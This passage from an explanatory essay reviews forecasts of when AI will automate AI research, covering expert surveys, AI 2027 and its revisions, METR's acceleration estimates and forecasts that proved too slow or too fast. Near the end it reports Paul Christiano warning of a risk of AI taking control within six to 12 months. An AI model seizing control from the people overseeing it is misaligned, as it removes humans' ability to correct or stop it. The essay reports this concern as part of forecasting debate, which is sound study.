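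The experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Supposing that AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it to. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

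METR concluded that month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. But there were so few participants that one or two could move a median by several points, and METR found signs that some had understood the question differently.

Both groups' baseline figures now look low, because a threefold acceleration would require much less further speedup over the next two years than the participants probably imagined. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace increased by another factor of 1.9 after October 2025, which together give 3.8 times the pace before 2024. The average over the two years to October 2026 would then be 2.9 times the pre-2024 pace, just short of threefold. With the ratio for all developers, 1.4, the average would be 2.4. This test is only approximate, because the index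 provides little information about the years before 2022 and the survey defined equal performance by economic value.

Jack Clark put the likelihood of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at "60%+", meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Clark didn't expect this in 2026, but thought that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably with a small model first. The public evidence convinced Clark that AI could do most of the engineering. Clark was less sure that it could supply creative ideas, but argued that it might not need to, since progress would continue without them, though more slowly.

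Clark's figure is more than twice Greenblatt's 26% for the same date. Some of the difference comes from the wording, because a system that "could plausibly" build a successor needn't do it as well as a company's staff would. The rest seems to come from how much each thinks research depends on judgement. Clark also helps run a company that is trying to automate its research, and so has both good information and a reason to believe in the project.

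Larger panels have been more cautious, and so far less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others from November and December 2025. They forecast signs of faster AI research, including the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% is five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. The test is very small, but the experts had clearly expected slower progress.

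The largest survey of AI researchers is older and asked a broader question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the survey's median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. The same respondents' median for the full automation of labour was 2116. An AI that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through. The review also found that wording alone could move answers by 10 to 15 years.

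### How AI 2027 has held up

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding around the start of 2027 and the rest of its research later that year. Its *Timelines Forecast* built on METR's time horizons but added the condition that the AI must be at least as fast and cheap as a person. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. It was never the whole group's central forecast, and Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030.

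The December 2025 model, with Lifland's median parameters, moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns and contained an error that made early speed-ups too large. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did the need for experiment compute and various new estimates of how time horizons would grow.

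Those were sensible corrections, but new evidence soon favored earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. In the simplified example with a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's two changes reduce the wait from 66 months to 42.

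The group also compares events with the scenario's pace. It judged that they were moving about 65% as fast in early 2026, and 70% to 90% as fast by August. AI 2027 put the automated coder 1.75 years after publication, so at three quarters of its pace the wait would be

$$\frac{1.75}{0.75} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$$

which gives mid-2027. This assumes that a fictional story got the order and spacing of events right and only the speed wrong. Its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to the mark, and so was its claim that Chinese developers would be about six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects as the story predicted, and the leading companies' security was probably worse than OpenBrain's.

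| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | 2032 |
| February 2026 | Kwa's model | 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Spring 2026 | Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
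| Spring 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |

### Forecasts that were too slow

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate. The slowdown hadn't come by the following autumn. Kokotajlo also feared that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons, just when they mattered most. That fear was better founded, since METR's tasks were already too short for the best models by May 2026.

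Cotra's forecast looked wrong even sooner. On January 14, 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the forecast hadn't strictly failed yet, but Opus 4.6 had covered perhaps half the predicted increase, measured in doublings, in a small part of the year. Cotra had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) considered that prediction wrong too, though less clearly wrong than it had first seemed.

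Greenblatt's error is more directly relevant to research automation. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7 by October, well above that range. With the lower ratio for all developers, the factor is about 1.3, and Greenblatt would have been almost right. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because six weeks before METR's assessment Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

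An earlier forecast by Greenblatt has done better. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* gave only a 15% chance that AI limited to eight-hour tasks would make overall progress more than twice as fast, and argued that such a speed-up would require more capable models. By the time METR measured roughly a doubling, the best models could do much longer tasks.

Forecasts based on computing power have also moved earlier. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used the human brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need, had a median of 2050. Davidson's 2023 model originally predicted human-level AI in about 2040. With later data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

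### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to use it as much as possible. Anthropic considers that figure conservative, so the 90% forecast may have come true there about a year late. The forecast was further off for software in general. The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of research automation, since people still chose the projects.

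Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists several abilities the prediction seems to require, including full or nearly full automation of AI research, and proposes counting the prediction as wrong if AI obviously has none of them by the start of July 2027. In August 2026, humans were involved in every task Anthropic had sampled from its own research. The company would have to go from there to nearly complete automation in under a year, in line with the most aggressive current forecasts.

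Forecasters can also overreact to a bad few months. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, new coding agents had made him feel left behind as a programmer. Lifland's median forecast for AI that beats experts at nearly everything moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026, then moved about a year and a half earlier that spring. Timelines began to shorten just as Wiblin finished a video explaining why they had lengthened.

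Forecasts were too early in expecting people to rely on AI for nearly all their code, but they mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve at work that computers can check. Setting research direction is neither kind of work, so the record of these forecasts gives little guidance about the part of research that people still do.

### Revisions since November 2026

Forecasters made their largest revision because METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, from about 15 points a year on the capability index to about 29 (凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口* ["Former OpenAI researcher changes position"], 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), with all of them now forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo,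 who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Under their definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The main argument for the new date is that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level reached five months later in AI 2027. The December 2025 model had assumed a smaller speed-up, which accounted for about two years of its delay, but the speed-up turned out to be larger than even AI 2027 had assumed for that point.

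The five-month lead then depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If the share were instead 44%, as Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute implies, AI's speed-up would be about 1.4, and the lead would shrink or disappear. The group published quickly and said its modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

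In Kwa's simpler model, the two-million-fold increase would take 5.7 years from January 2026 at the old growth rate. At 1.9 times that rate in logarithmic terms, it would take about three years, so automation would reach 99% around the end of 2028. At 1.4 times, it would do so in early 2030. A 2027 date would require something more, such as further acceleration or a rapid improvement in research judgement. In August, the AI Futures Project had some evidence of such an improvement from preliminary P-Zero Research results, which suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgement on tasks with checkable answers.

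Other forecasters reached similar dates with simpler methods. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. He projected that an AI system would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection relies on very few data points, and the share of research Claude leads can rise much faster than its ability does.

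*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected further reactions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world gradually. He now thought very rapid progress was close, saw a risk of AI taking control within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained unconvinced.

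In July, before METR's assessment, Wiblin said that automating research may require long, messy tasks on which AI lags many years behind its performance in software engineering. A trend in software engineering can't show how long that lag will be. This is still a good reason for doubt, and METR's assessment does little to weaken it because the acceleration it found comes mainly from well-specified tasks.

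Sarma and colleagues point out that few predictions about advanced AI have resolved, so forecasters have little evidence of how far to trust their methods. The forecasts for 2027 will add to that evidence within about a year. The AI Futures Project's central forecast will have been wrong if, at the end of 2027, a leading company would still rather have its best researchers without AI than AI without its researchers.
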